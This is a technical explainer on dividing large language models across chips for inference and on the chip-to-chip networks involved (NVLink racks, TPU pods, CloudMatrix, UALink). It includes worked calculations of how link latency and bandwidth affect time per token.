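# Fast chip-to-chip links in large-model inference: NVLink racks, TPU pods and the cost of splitting a model across slower networks

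## How a large model is divided among chips

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Running a trained model to produce text is called inference. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers by which the model multiplies its input. Companies run the largest models on groups of chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units, mostly from Nvidia) or Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units). The chips in a group exchange data while they work on each token, and how much and how often they do so depends on how the operator has divided the model among them. Splitting a model between two chips can require one small transfer per token, or dozens of exchanges that each make both chips wait.

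### From one token to the next

Almost all of these models are transformers, which means a stack of layers that run in a fixed order. A token enters the stack as a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden state. In each layer an attention block mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. Most of the work in both blocks consists of multiplying the hidden state by large matrices of weights. A layer cannot start before the previous layer has finished. After the last layer, one more multiplication yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, the serving software picks a token, and that token joins the text. The next pass through the stack takes the new token as its input, so it cannot start any earlier. (Speculative decoding loosens this rule somewhat: a cheap method guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one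 pass.)

Every pass needs the model's weights, which sit in the chip's main memory because the cache near the arithmetic circuits is far too small to hold them. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Each of its 80 layers takes up about 1.75 gigabytes, while a GPU has 50 megabytes of cache. The chip therefore has to read all the weights from main memory again for each token.

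Batching spreads that cost. The server runs many requests together, and one reading of the weights serves them all. For a single chip and short texts, Erdil writes the time per token as the larger of two terms:

time per token = max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the number of bytes per parameter, *B* the bytes per second the chip can read from memory, *b* the number of requests in the batch, and *C* the chip's arithmetic operations per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The reading term does not contain *b*, so extra requests add no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at *b* = *pC* / (2*B*). For a chip that can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations and read 3 trillion bytes per second, with two-byte parameters, this is about 330 requests.

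The same reasoning applies to the two phases of inference, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so they go through each layer together, with perhaps thousands sharing one reading of the weights, and arithmetic usually limits speed. In decode, the model writes its answer, and each request contributes one token per pass. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes prefill as typically compute-bound and decode as often memory-bound.

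Attention needs data about every earlier token, which the server stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each pass. The cache is named for the "key" and "value" vectors that attention uses. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache size of 516 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model designed to compress the cache. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would therefore occupy about 52 gigabytes with Llama and 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek. Batching does not reduce the amount stored per conversation, because each request has its own cache.

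Many of the largest models are also mixture-of-experts models. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), these replace the feed-forward block with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, with the gate picking 16 of 896 experts. This reduces arithmetic but not the memory needed to hold the model, since any expert may be needed next. The chips also read fewer weights, but the saving shrinks as the batch grows. If the gate chose at random, a batch of 200 tokens would use about 97 percent of the experts in a Kimi K3 layer.

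At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used Nvidia H100s with 94 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3's weights alone would need at least fifteen of these chips.

### Latency, bandwidth and two kinds of network

Once several chips share a model, messages between them become part of the time per token. Engineers usually estimate the time of a message as a fixed delay plus a delay that grows with its size:

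time = latency + size / bandwidth

Latency is the time it takes to start a transfer and get the first bit across. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link moves per second once the transfer is running. Which one matters more depends on the size of the message. Suppose a link has a latency of 10 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. For a message of 8 kibibytes, the latency is 10 microseconds and moving the data takes less than 0.2, so a link with ten times the bandwidth would make almost no difference. For a message of 16 mebibytes, moving the data takes about 335 microseconds, so the faster link would remove most of the delay. Both sizes come from *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026), which calculates them for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with a hidden state of 4,096 two-byte numbers. The hidden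 state of one token in decode takes up 8 kibibytes, and the hidden states of a 2,048-token prefill chunk take up 16 mebibytes.

Data centers have two networks for these messages. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by very fast dedicated links, usually within a server, a rack or a TPU pod. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes GPU domains in which every pair of chips has a direct path with the same latency and bandwidth. The scale-out network connects servers or racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet and reaches far more machines. Its messages pass through several switches and share links with other traffic, so their speed varies, and each chip has roughly a tenth of the bandwidth it has inside the domain. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking*, exchanges that recur throughout the model gain most from staying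 inside the scale-up domain, while coarser traffic, such as the routing of whole requests, can go outside it.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among chips. The usual form comes from *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), which Nvidia developed for training. A very small feed-forward block can show how matrix multiplication determines what the chips must communicate.

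Suppose the hidden state is *x* = (1, 2). The block multiplies *x* by a matrix *A* with rows (3, 4) and (−1, −1), replaces any negative numbers in the result with zero, and then multiplies by a matrix *B* with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3). (Megatron-LM uses a smoother function instead of replacing negative numbers with zero, but the consequences are the same.) On one chip, *x* times *A* gives (1, 2), which has no negative numbers to replace, and multiplying by *B* gives (9, 7).

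For two chips, the trick is to cut *A* into columns and *B* into rows:

| Step | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights held | Column (3, −1) of *A*, row (5, 1) of *B* | Column (4, −1) of *A*, row (2, 3) of *B* |
| *x* times own column of *A* | 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1 | 1×4 + 2×(−1) = 2 |
| Negative results set to zero | 1 | 2 |
| Result times own row of *B* | (5, 1) | (4, 6) |
| After adding across chips | (9, 7) | (9, 7) |

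Each chip has done half of the multiplications and read half of the weights. Their partial results, (5, 1) and (4, 6), must be added before the next layer can run. The chips do this with an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every chip holding the sum.

Cutting *A* into rows would have required an additional exchange between the chips in the middle of the block. After the first multiplication, chip 1 would hold (3, 4) and chip 2 would hold (−2, −2), which add up to the correct (1, 2). Setting negatives to zero before adding would give (3, 4), which is wrong, so the chips would have to add their results first. The column-then-row order avoids this exchange. Attention splits in a similar way. It consists of many independent "heads" divided among the chips, which combine their partial results only after the block's final matrix. The method of Shoeybi and colleagues therefore needs only two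 all-reduces per layer in the forward pass, the only pass in inference.

Some calculations include four sums across chips per layer instead of two. Erdil uses four for large groups of chips, where splitting every matrix along both dimensions reduces memory reads and network traffic. With that split, each of a layer's four successive multiplications ends in its own sum. Small groups still need only two sums per layer.

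Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with two all-reduces each, or 64 per pass, and Xu and colleagues count one more for the step that turns tokens into vectors, for a total of 65. A 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer take one prefill pass and 127 decode passes, or 8,320 all-reduces. In decode, each all-reduce sums a vector of 8 kibibytes per request in the batch. Adding chips doesn't change the number of all-reduces or the size of the vector.

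The work inside each all-reduce grows with the number of chips. *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic by Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes the common ring method. The chips form a circle and cut the vector into as many chunks as there are chips. The chunks travel round the circle once while each chip adds its own share, until every chip holds one finished chunk. They then travel round again so that every chip gets all of them. With *p* chips this takes 2(*p* − 1) steps, and each chip sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the size of the vector. Going from two chips to eight raises the data each chip sends from 1 to 1.75 times the size of the vector, while the number of steps, each with its own latency, goes from 2 to 14. Tree-shaped methods need fewer steps and often suit small messages better.

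The chips have to wait for all of this because the next block needs the complete sum, and ordinary tensor parallelism does not overlap the communication with other computation. Devraj and colleagues point to a further wait that the formula for message time leaves out. An all-reduce cannot finish on any chip until every chip has contributed, so chips that reach it early sit idle until the slowest one does. More bandwidth does not shorten this wait.

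### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism leaves the matrices whole and gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. *The Life of a Token* uses the example of GPT-3, with its 96 layers spread over 8 GPUs, 12 to each. The first chip runs its layers and sends the hidden state to the second, and so on. *GPipe* (2018), an early pipeline-parallel training system, works with any network that is a sequence of layers.

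Pipeline parallelism creates little traffic between chips. A pipeline of *p* stages has *p* − 1 boundaries, and each token's hidden state crosses each boundary once per pass. Each transfer involves only two neighboring chips and requires no summing. Bhimani and colleagues note that in vLLM, a widely used serving program, Llama-style models send a second vector of the same size along with the hidden state. Decoding one token with Llama-3.1-8B on two chips therefore takes a single transfer of 16 kibibytes. Tensor parallelism on the same two chips takes 64 all-reduces of 8 kibibytes, so each chip sends 512 kibibytes in all.

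A token passes through every stage in turn, and each receiving stage has to wait for the transfer. Splitting a model into stages therefore provides more memory but does not make decode faster for a single request. Each chip reads only its own share of the weights, but the chips read one after another, so the total reading time stays the same. While one chip works, the others are idle, and engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble.

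Sending more requests through a pipeline reduces the share of time its chips sit idle, known as the bubble. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, model the total time for *W* pieces of work on *P* stages as *W* + *P* − 1 stage intervals. On four stages, one piece takes four intervals and each chip works in only one of them, while twelve pieces take fifteen intervals and each chip works in twelve. A single long prompt can supply these pieces, because the server can cut it into chunks that follow each other down the pipeline. During decode, a request's next token cannot enter the first stage until its current token has left the last one, so keeping every chip busy takes at least as many separate groups of requests as there are stages. This is a reason to judge a pipeline by both throughput per chip and speed per user. With enough requests in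 flight, throughput per chip can be good, but the time each user waits for a token still includes every stage and every transfer.

### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models can also be divided by expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. It does not split the attention blocks, and each chip commonly runs attention for its own share of the requests. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the gate selects experts for every token, and the chips send the hidden states to the chips that hold those experts. This exchange is called the dispatch. After the experts process the hidden states, a second exchange, called the combine, returns the results to the chips that the tokens came from. Both exchanges are all-to-all, meaning that every chip may have different data for every other chip.

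The size of an all-to-all, unlike that of an all-reduce, depends on how many experts the gate picks, because a copy of each token goes to every expert picked. Zhao and colleagues count nine copies per token in DeepSeek-V3, eight for chosen experts and one for an expert that all tokens share. Each copy is a hidden state of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way to the expert and two on the way back. That makes about 190 kilobytes per token in each layer. Their calculation applies this to all 61 layers, which gives 122 exchanges and roughly 11.5 megabytes for every token the model produces. It assumes that every copy crosses the network, so the total would be lower if some tokens' experts were on the same chip.

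A token cannot leave the layer until its results return from the experts, so each exchange adds to the time per token. DeepSeek keeps the chips busy during the exchange by splitting each batch in two and computing one half while the other half's data cross the network. This protects throughput as long as the exchange takes no longer than the computation it overlaps. A popular expert is harder to handle, because the chip that holds it gets more work than the others and makes them wait. Tensor parallelism avoids this imbalance by giving every chip an equal share of the work.

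### Replication and mixed layouts

The simplest use of extra chips is to run another copy of the model. This is called data parallelism, and *How to Scale Your Model*, an online book from Google DeepMind, lists it as one of four main techniques, along with tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. In training, the copies must regularly combine their updates. In inference, the weights do not change and the requests are independent, so the replicas exchange nothing. A router sends each request to one replica, which returns the answer. Erdil's formula also shows that a replica is worth adding once a batch is so large that arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that point, adding requests to the batch slows all of them without lowering the cost per token.

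Replication cannot make a single answer faster or help with a model that is too large for the chips at hand. Each replica of a frontier model is itself split across a group of chips in one or more of the other ways. Xu and colleagues describe a common arrangement, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers. This keeps the frequent all-reduces on the fast links, and only the transfers between stages use the scale-out network. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also lists sequence and context parallelism, which can be combined with the other techniques.

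The best layout for a model can differ between phases, such as training and decode. *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 spreads its experts over groups of 64 chips in training and up to 320 in decode. DeepSeek also runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so the KV cache has to move from one group to the other. This transfer is about 0.7 gigabytes for a 10,000-token prompt, but it happens only once per request, and SemiAnalysis says a scale-out network can carry some transfers of this kind.

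The table sets out the pattern for one pass through the model, which in decode means one new token per request.

| Way of splitting | What each chip holds | What the chips send | How often per pass | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the matrices in every layer | Partial results the size of the hidden state, summed by all-reduce | Twice per layer, or four times in some large groups | Every chip in the group, at every exchange |
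| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | The hidden state, from one stage to the next | Once per boundary between stages | The next stage, unless other requests keep it busy |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Hidden states to the chosen experts and back, by all-to-all | Twice per mixture-of-experts layer | Every token; the chips too, unless another part of the batch keeps them busy |
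| Replication | The whole model, or one replica's share of it | Nothing between replicas | Never | No one |

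## What the hardware specifications show

The links that carry these exchanges differ in bandwidth by a factor of more than ten thousand. The fastest ones join chips inside a scale-up domain. Nvidia's domains grew from eight GPUs in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to 72 in the Blackwell generation. Google's domains hold thousands of TPUs, though a message between two TPUs may have to pass through many others.

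### From eight GPUs to seventy-two

Nvidia's DGX A100 is a typical eight-GPU server. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes its GPUs as connected through six switch chips. Each GPU has twelve links to the switches, using Nvidia's own NVLink technology, which together carry 300 GB/s in each direction. A GPU can reach every other GPU at the same speed, so software doesn't have to account for which GPUs are adjacent. H100 servers have the same form, with 450 GB/s per GPU in each direction.

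Eight H100s are too few for a model the size of Kimi K3. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 put 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled rack. If each GPU had the 180 gigabytes of memory of a Blackwell B200, a rack would hold about 13 terabytes.

Raffi and colleagues report that the GB300 version has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays, each with two switch chips. Every GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip. Each port carries 50 GB/s each way, for a total of 900 GB/s each way per GPU. A message between any two GPUs crosses only one switch chip, and a large transfer can be spread across all 18 chips at once.

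The next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the 72 GPUs and uses sixth-generation NVLink to double each GPU's bandwidth to 1,800 GB/s in each direction. Nvidia lists 28.8 TB/s for each four-chip switch tray and 260 TB/s for the rack, which implies nine trays, as before, but now 36 switch chips. About 5,000 cables connect the switches to the GPUs.

The switches can also do arithmetic, which matters for tensor parallelism because they can add up the chips' partial results and return the sum. Each chip then sends its vector once and waits for one round trip to the switch, instead of the 14 steps of an eight-chip ring. Nvidia also claims a third of the latency of scale-up networks built from off-the-shelf Ethernet, but this is a vendor's comparison with its competitors, and Nvidia gives only the ratio, not the latencies themselves.

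### TPU pods and the two-direction problem

Google wires its TPUs directly to each other. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes pods of up to 9,216 Ironwood chips (the seventh TPU generation) in a three-dimensional torus. A torus is a grid in which each chip links to six neighbors, two along each dimension, and the ends of every row connect to form a ring. Each pod is built from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, joined by optical circuit switches. The switches redirect whole beams of light, so they can change which cubes are neighbors, but they do not route individual messages.

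Comparing these links with NVLink requires some care, because vendors often add the two directions together. Google's launch announcement, as quoted in insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025), puts the chip-to-chip network at 9.6 terabits per second. The conversion takes two steps:

9.6 Tbit/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,200 GB/s in both directions

1,200 GB/s ÷ 2 = 600 GB/s in one direction

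Bidirectional figures must be halved before they are compared with one-way figures, and this step is easy to miss. Google Cloud labels Ironwood's 1,200 GB/s "bidirectional", but a conference slide from Google (2025) gives 1.2 TB/s per chip without stating a direction. That looks faster than the GB300's 900 GB/s in each direction, but Ironwood has only 600 GB/s in each direction, two thirds as much. The same mistake exaggerates the gap between NVLink and ordinary networks, because vendors usually quote network adapters in one direction only. Nvidia's 1.8 TB/s for a GB300 is 36 times the 50 GB/s of a 400-gigabit adapter, but the ratio is 18 when both are measured in one direction.

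### Hops, and which traffic suits which network

All pairs of GPUs in an NVL72 rack are equally far apart, but in a torus the distance between two chips depends on their positions. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate the greatest distance for 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus. Each row is a ring, so a message never has to travel more than halfway round it, and the farthest chip is 8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops away. If each hop takes about a microsecond, a small message takes about 16 microseconds to get there.

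Long routes also use up bandwidth, since a message that makes eight hops occupies eight links. An Ironwood chip divides its 600 GB/s among six links, so each link carries 100 GB/s each way. Cutting the 8 × 8 × 16 torus across its long side into two halves of 512 chips severs 128 links, two in each of the 64 long rings. Together these links carry 12.8 TB/s in one direction. In all-to-all traffic, where every chip sends equal amounts to all the others, half of what each chip sends has to cross the cut. Each chip's share of the crossing is 12.8 TB/s ÷ 512 = 25 GB/s, so it can send at most 50 GB/s in total, a twelfth of its specified bandwidth. The same calculation gives 200 GB/s for a single 64-chip cube.

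None of this hurts traffic between neighbors, such as a ring all-reduce, since a torus consists of rings. The number of links per chip also stays at six whether the pod has 64 chips or 9,216, while linking every pair directly would take 71 links per chip for just 72 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi therefore recommend the torus for the neighbor-to-neighbor traffic of dense training, but say it adds latency to the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models.

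Google split its eighth-generation TPU into separate chips for training and serving. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips, which fill 300 racks according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* traces the torus back to the second generation. The serving chip, TPU 8i, replaces it with a hierarchical network called Boardfly. Four chips share a board, eight boards connected by copper cables form a group of 32 chips, and optical circuit switches link 36 groups. The total is 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. No two of them are more than seven hops apart, and Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 50 percent better latency for communication-heavy work.

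Both chips have twice Ironwood's link bandwidth. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 19.2 terabits per second for TPU 8i, or 1,200 GB/s each way after the same conversion. In November 2026 Google added two versions, which Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) presents as part of the same generation. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 8i Max as "coming soon", with double the compute and memory bandwidth of 8i.

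Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses switches, like Nvidia's racks, but has two layers of them, and all its links are optical. In the usual two-layer arrangement, as described in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of eleven scale-up technologies, each chip connects to a "leaf" switch and the leaves connect to "spine" switches. A message between chips on different leaves therefore crosses three switches. The second layer lets the domain grow beyond the ports of one layer, but it also makes paths longer and increases contention between the layers.

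Huawei's system makes up for slower chips by using more of them. By the survey's figures, an Ascend 910C does about 0.78 quadrillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, roughly a third of what a B200 does. But 384 of them total about 300 quadrillion, against 162 quadrillion for 72 B200s, and have nearly four times the memory. A model can use that combined capacity only if the network lets hundreds of chips work together, so Huawei's design depends more on its links than Nvidia's does.

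### Link speeds side by side

The table gives one-direction bandwidth per chip, except in the last two rows, which give it per connection, and several chips may share a connection. InfiniBand and RoCE (a form of Ethernet) let a network adapter read and write memory on another machine without involving that machine's processor. Vendors seldom publish latencies, so those in the table are rough magnitudes for a small message on an uncongested network.

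| Link | What it joins | Bandwidth, one direction | Typical latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs in a rack | 1,800 GB/s | About 1 µs |
| NVLink, GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 GPUs in a rack | 900 GB/s | About 1 µs |
| NVLink, H100 server | 8 GPUs | 450 GB/s | About 1 µs |
| TPU 8t and 8i links | Up to 9,600 or 1,024 chips | 1,200 GB/s | About 1 µs per hop |
| TPU Ironwood links | Up to 9,216 chips | 600 GB/s | About 1 µs per hop |
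| PCIe Gen6, 16 lanes | Chips, CPU and adapters in a server | About 128 GB/s | About 1 µs |
| InfiniBand or RoCE | Servers and racks | About 50 GB/s, newest 100 | A few µs |
| Ordinary data-center Ethernet | Servers | About 1 to 12 GB/s | Tens of µs |
| Home internet (20 to 500 Mbit/s) | Households | 0.0025 to 0.06 GB/s | Tens of ms |

The 16-mebibyte prefill message takes about 335 microseconds at 50 GB/s. It would take about 19 microseconds at the full speed of a GB300's links, and between 0.3 and 7 seconds over a home connection. For the 8-kibibyte decode message, NVLink is a few microseconds faster than InfiniBand, and a home connection is some ten thousand times slower than either.

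Bandwidth drops more sharply at the edge of the domain for TPUs than for GPUs. Google Cloud gives each Ironwood chip 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s) on the data-center network, which is one forty-eighth of its bandwidth inside the pod. TPU 8t has up to four times as much bandwidth outside the pod, so its ratio of inside to outside bandwidth is at best 24 to 1. Xu, Su and colleagues point out that several chips may share one network adapter, so in any data center the adapter's full rate is an upper limit on what each chip gets.

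### Specified and measured bandwidth

Programs move data somewhat more slowly than a link's specified rate. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on copying model weights quickly between GPUs, reports that a single copy between GPUs in different trays of a GB300 NVL72 reached 825 to 826 GB/s. That is 92 percent of the specified 900 GB/s, which is very good for a computer network.

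Zhu and colleagues varied the size of a single transfer from 1 megabyte to 32 gigabytes, and the copy reached full speed only above about 2 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte it ran at 47 GB/s, about 5 percent of the specification. Transferring a megabyte at that rate takes 21 microseconds, while moving the data at full speed would take just over one. Starting and finishing the transfer took up the other 20 or so.

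That overhead does not apply to all NVLink traffic. The tests used the GPU's copy engine, a unit for moving large blocks of data. Communication libraries can instead let a running GPU program read and write another GPU's memory directly, which suits small messages much better. Still, the result shows that dividing a message's size by 900 GB/s does not reliably give its transfer time.

The same experiments show that a GPU's own links limit its total bandwidth, however fast the switch is. When eight GPUs copied from one source at the same time, each got only about 104 GB/s, because all eight copies shared the source's links. An NVL72 rack gives every pair of GPUs a fast path, but pairs that have a GPU in common split its bandwidth when they transfer simultaneously. Expert parallelism could run into this limit when many tokens need an expert on the same chip.

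### What limits the size of a domain

Cable reach is one obstacle to building an Nvidia domain of a thousand GPUs instead of 72. Passive copper is cheap and reliable, but its reach shrinks as the signal gets faster. Xu, Su and colleagues report that at 200 gigabits per second per lane, it cannot cover normal distances between racks without extra chips to restore the signal, which use more power and add latency. Copper therefore favors putting all the GPUs in one rack, where power supply and cooling limit their number.

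Optical cables reach much farther than copper, but according to the survey, conventional ones can consume more power and have shown failure rates up to a hundred times higher. Failures are a serious problem in a domain with thousands of cables, because one unstable link can slow a collective exchange for every chip taking part.

The number of ports on each switch also limits how many GPUs a single layer of switches can connect. In the GB300 rack, each of the 18 switch chips uses 72 ports, one per GPU, so a 73rd GPU would need another port on all 18. Nvidia could build switches with more ports, or halve the speed of each port to get twice as many. Halving the speed adds no total capacity, so each GPU would get less bandwidth unless the number of switches also doubled. The other option is to add a second layer of switches, as in CloudMatrix.

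Larger domains also contain more parts that can fail. ServeTheHome reports that Google designs its pods on the assumption that some chips will be faulty. When a chip fails in a TPU 8t pod, the optical switches disconnect it and connect a spare, and the job resumes from a saved state. This works well for training, where the failure causes a short interruption. Users waiting for answers would notice the interruption sooner, and an operator may prefer several smaller replicas for that reason alone. Nvidia's Vera Rubin lets technicians replace a switch tray while the rack is running, and the rack can stay in service with some trays missing.

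### Planned domains and open standards

Nvidia has announced a 576-GPU domain, Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576, which Xu, Su and colleagues list as having two layers of switches. Nvidia's roadmap goes up to a 1,152-GPU domain, 16 times the size of an NVL72, and relies on co-packaged optics, which convert between electrical signals and light inside the chip package instead of in a separate module. The Vera Rubin POD, which Zhu and colleagues include in a comparison of rack-scale systems, also has 1,152 GPUs, but they are spread across several racks and NVLink does not join them all into one domain.

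NVLink belongs to Nvidia, and Google does not offer its TPU links for other companies' chips. Several groups are writing open specifications so that buyers can combine chips and switches from different makers. The most complete is UALink, which comes from a consortium. Its first specification for 200-gigabit lanes came out in April 2025, and a second version in April 2026 added arithmetic in the switches. UALink allows up to 1,024 chips behind a single layer of switches. The chip limit comes from the address format, which uses ten bits to identify each chip. UALink does not allow the connections between switches that a second layer would need.

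Other groups base their designs on Ethernet. Broadcom contributed one called SUE to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs. SUE also has a limit of 1,024 chips. The project's own specification, ESUN, covers the lower layers of the network and leaves the rest to others. Both designs cut the overhead of standard Ethernet. Xu, Su and colleagues calculate that 256 bytes of data occupy 334 bytes on the wire with RoCE over IPv4. The total could be as low as 278 with SUE, but that is a best case because the published format leaves some fields out of the count.

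These designs also borrow methods that NVLink and Google's TPU links already use to keep delays short and predictable. The receiver grants the sender credits for its free buffer space, and the sender transmits only as much as the credits allow, which prevents overflow. When a link corrupts data, the device at the transmitting end of that link resends it, so the original sender does not have to. Ordinary networks can also recover from losses, but they often take much longer.

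As of November 2026, the survey describes UALink's products as still emerging, while NVLink and Google's TPU links have been in production for years. A limit of 1,024 chips in a specification is therefore weak evidence of what an operator could buy or how well it would run. AMD's Helios rack, which Zhu and colleagues describe as carrying UALink over Ethernet, will be one of the tests of the open designs.

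### From specified speed to speed in use

Nvidia advertises the highest bandwidth figures, but writes that such figures "aren't sufficient" for judging a scale-up network. For inference, this is mostly because the messages are small. With 64 requests in a batch, an all-reduce in decode for Llama-3.1-8B sums half a mebibyte of data, about half the size of the smallest transfer that Zhu and colleagues timed. Moving that much data at 900 GB/s takes less than a microsecond, so doubling the link speed could save only a fraction of a microsecond per exchange. How much of the bandwidth prefill and decode use depends on the model, the batch and the software, and establishing it takes calculation and measurement.

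## Calculations for tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism makes a model faster when the chips save more time on reading weights than they lose on exchanging data. A short formula for both times lets one estimate how slow a link can get before the split no longer saves time.

### The time per token

Erdil extends the single-chip formula to a group of *n* chips by dividing the reading and arithmetic times by *n* and adding the exchanges:

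time per token = max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* ) / *n* + *L* × *k* × *t*

*L* is the number of layers, *k* the number of exchanges per layer and *t* the time one exchange takes. The other letters mean the same as in the single-chip formula. Adding chips shrinks the first part of the formula but not the second, and *t* usually grows with the size of the group.

The time of one exchange has a latency part and a transfer part. For a ring all-reduce of *S* bytes among *n* chips, it is

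*t* = 2(*n* − 1) × *a* + [2(*n* − 1) / *n*] × *S* / *W*

where *a* is the latency of one step and *W* the link bandwidth per chip in one direction. Yao and colleagues replace the first term with a single startup time that grows only slowly with the number of chips, and their version closely fits measurements of NCCL, Nvidia's communication library.

A ring performs poorly when it spans more than one server. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses separate latencies for links inside and between servers. In its model, a ring of 16 GPUs in two servers takes 30 steps, each as slow as a step between servers. A tree adds up the results within each server before sending anything out, so it takes 14 fast steps and two slow ones. Doubling the number of servers adds two more slow steps.

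Erdil takes numbers for the tree from NCCL's own source code, which includes latency estimates for each type of link:

latency = 6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (GPUs per server − 1) + 10 µs × log2(number of servers)

Starting the exchange takes a fixed 6.8 microseconds. Each additional GPU in a server adds 1.2 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips

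Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. At two bytes per parameter, its weights occupy 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so a single one would take 42.4 milliseconds to read them, if it had enough memory to hold them. Eight H100s take 5.3 milliseconds. With two all-reduces per layer, each pass needs 160 exchanges, and their latency alone comes to:

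8 GPUs in one server: 6.8 + 1.2 × 7 = 15.2 µs; 160 × 15.2 µs = 2.4 ms

16 GPUs in two servers: 6.8 + 1.2 × 7 + 10 = 25.2 µs; 160 × 25.2 µs = 4.0 ms

Chips on the internet, 30 ms per exchange: 160 × 30 ms = 4.8 s

With a single request, the eight-GPU server needs 7.7 milliseconds per token, or about 129 tokens per second. Sixteen GPUs in two servers need 6.7 milliseconds, or about 150 tokens per second. The second server halves the reading time, which saves slightly more time than the slower exchanges add, but doubling the hardware increases speed by only 16 percent. With the model split over the internet, the user waits almost five seconds for each token.

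The 30-millisecond figure is for a method that suits long distances. Each chip sends a different piece of its vector directly to every other chip, adds up the pieces it receives, and sends the sum to all the others. That takes two one-way trips, or one round trip. A ring of eight chips would take 14 one-way trips of 15 milliseconds each, so generating a token would take more than half a minute.

Larger batches add transfer time. With 64 requests, each all-reduce sums 64 × 8,192 numbers of two bytes, or about 1.05 megabytes. On eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times that, about 1.84 megabytes, both in a ring and in the direct method. The transfers for one pass then take:

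At 450 GB/s: 1.84 MB ÷ 450 GB/s = 4.1 µs; × 160 = 0.65 ms

At 50 GB/s: 1.84 MB ÷ 50 GB/s = 36.7 µs; × 160 = 5.9 ms

At 1 Gbit/s (0.125 GB/s): 1.84 MB ÷ 0.125 GB/s = 14.7 ms; × 160 = 2.35 s

The first figure is somewhat low. According to Erdil, NCCL's lowest-latency protocol uses only half of the link's bandwidth for data, which would raise the figure to 1.3 milliseconds.

To isolate the effect of the link, suppose an operator keeps the same eight H100s but puts each in its own server. Erdil's formula then gives 6.8 + 10 × 3 = 36.8 microseconds per exchange. The table compares this layout with a single server and with eight chips connected over the internet.

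| Where the eight chips are | Reading | Latency | Transfer, 64 requests | Time per token, 1 request | Time per token, 64 requests | Throughput per chip, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 450 GB/s | 5.3 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.65 ms | 7.7 ms | 8.4 ms | 950 tokens/s |
| Eight servers, 50 GB/s | 5.3 ms | 5.9 ms | 5.9 ms | 11.3 ms | 17.1 ms | 470 tokens/s |
| Internet, 1 Gbit/s and 30 ms | 5.3 ms | 4.8 s | 2.35 s | 4.8 s | 7.2 s | 1.1 tokens/s |

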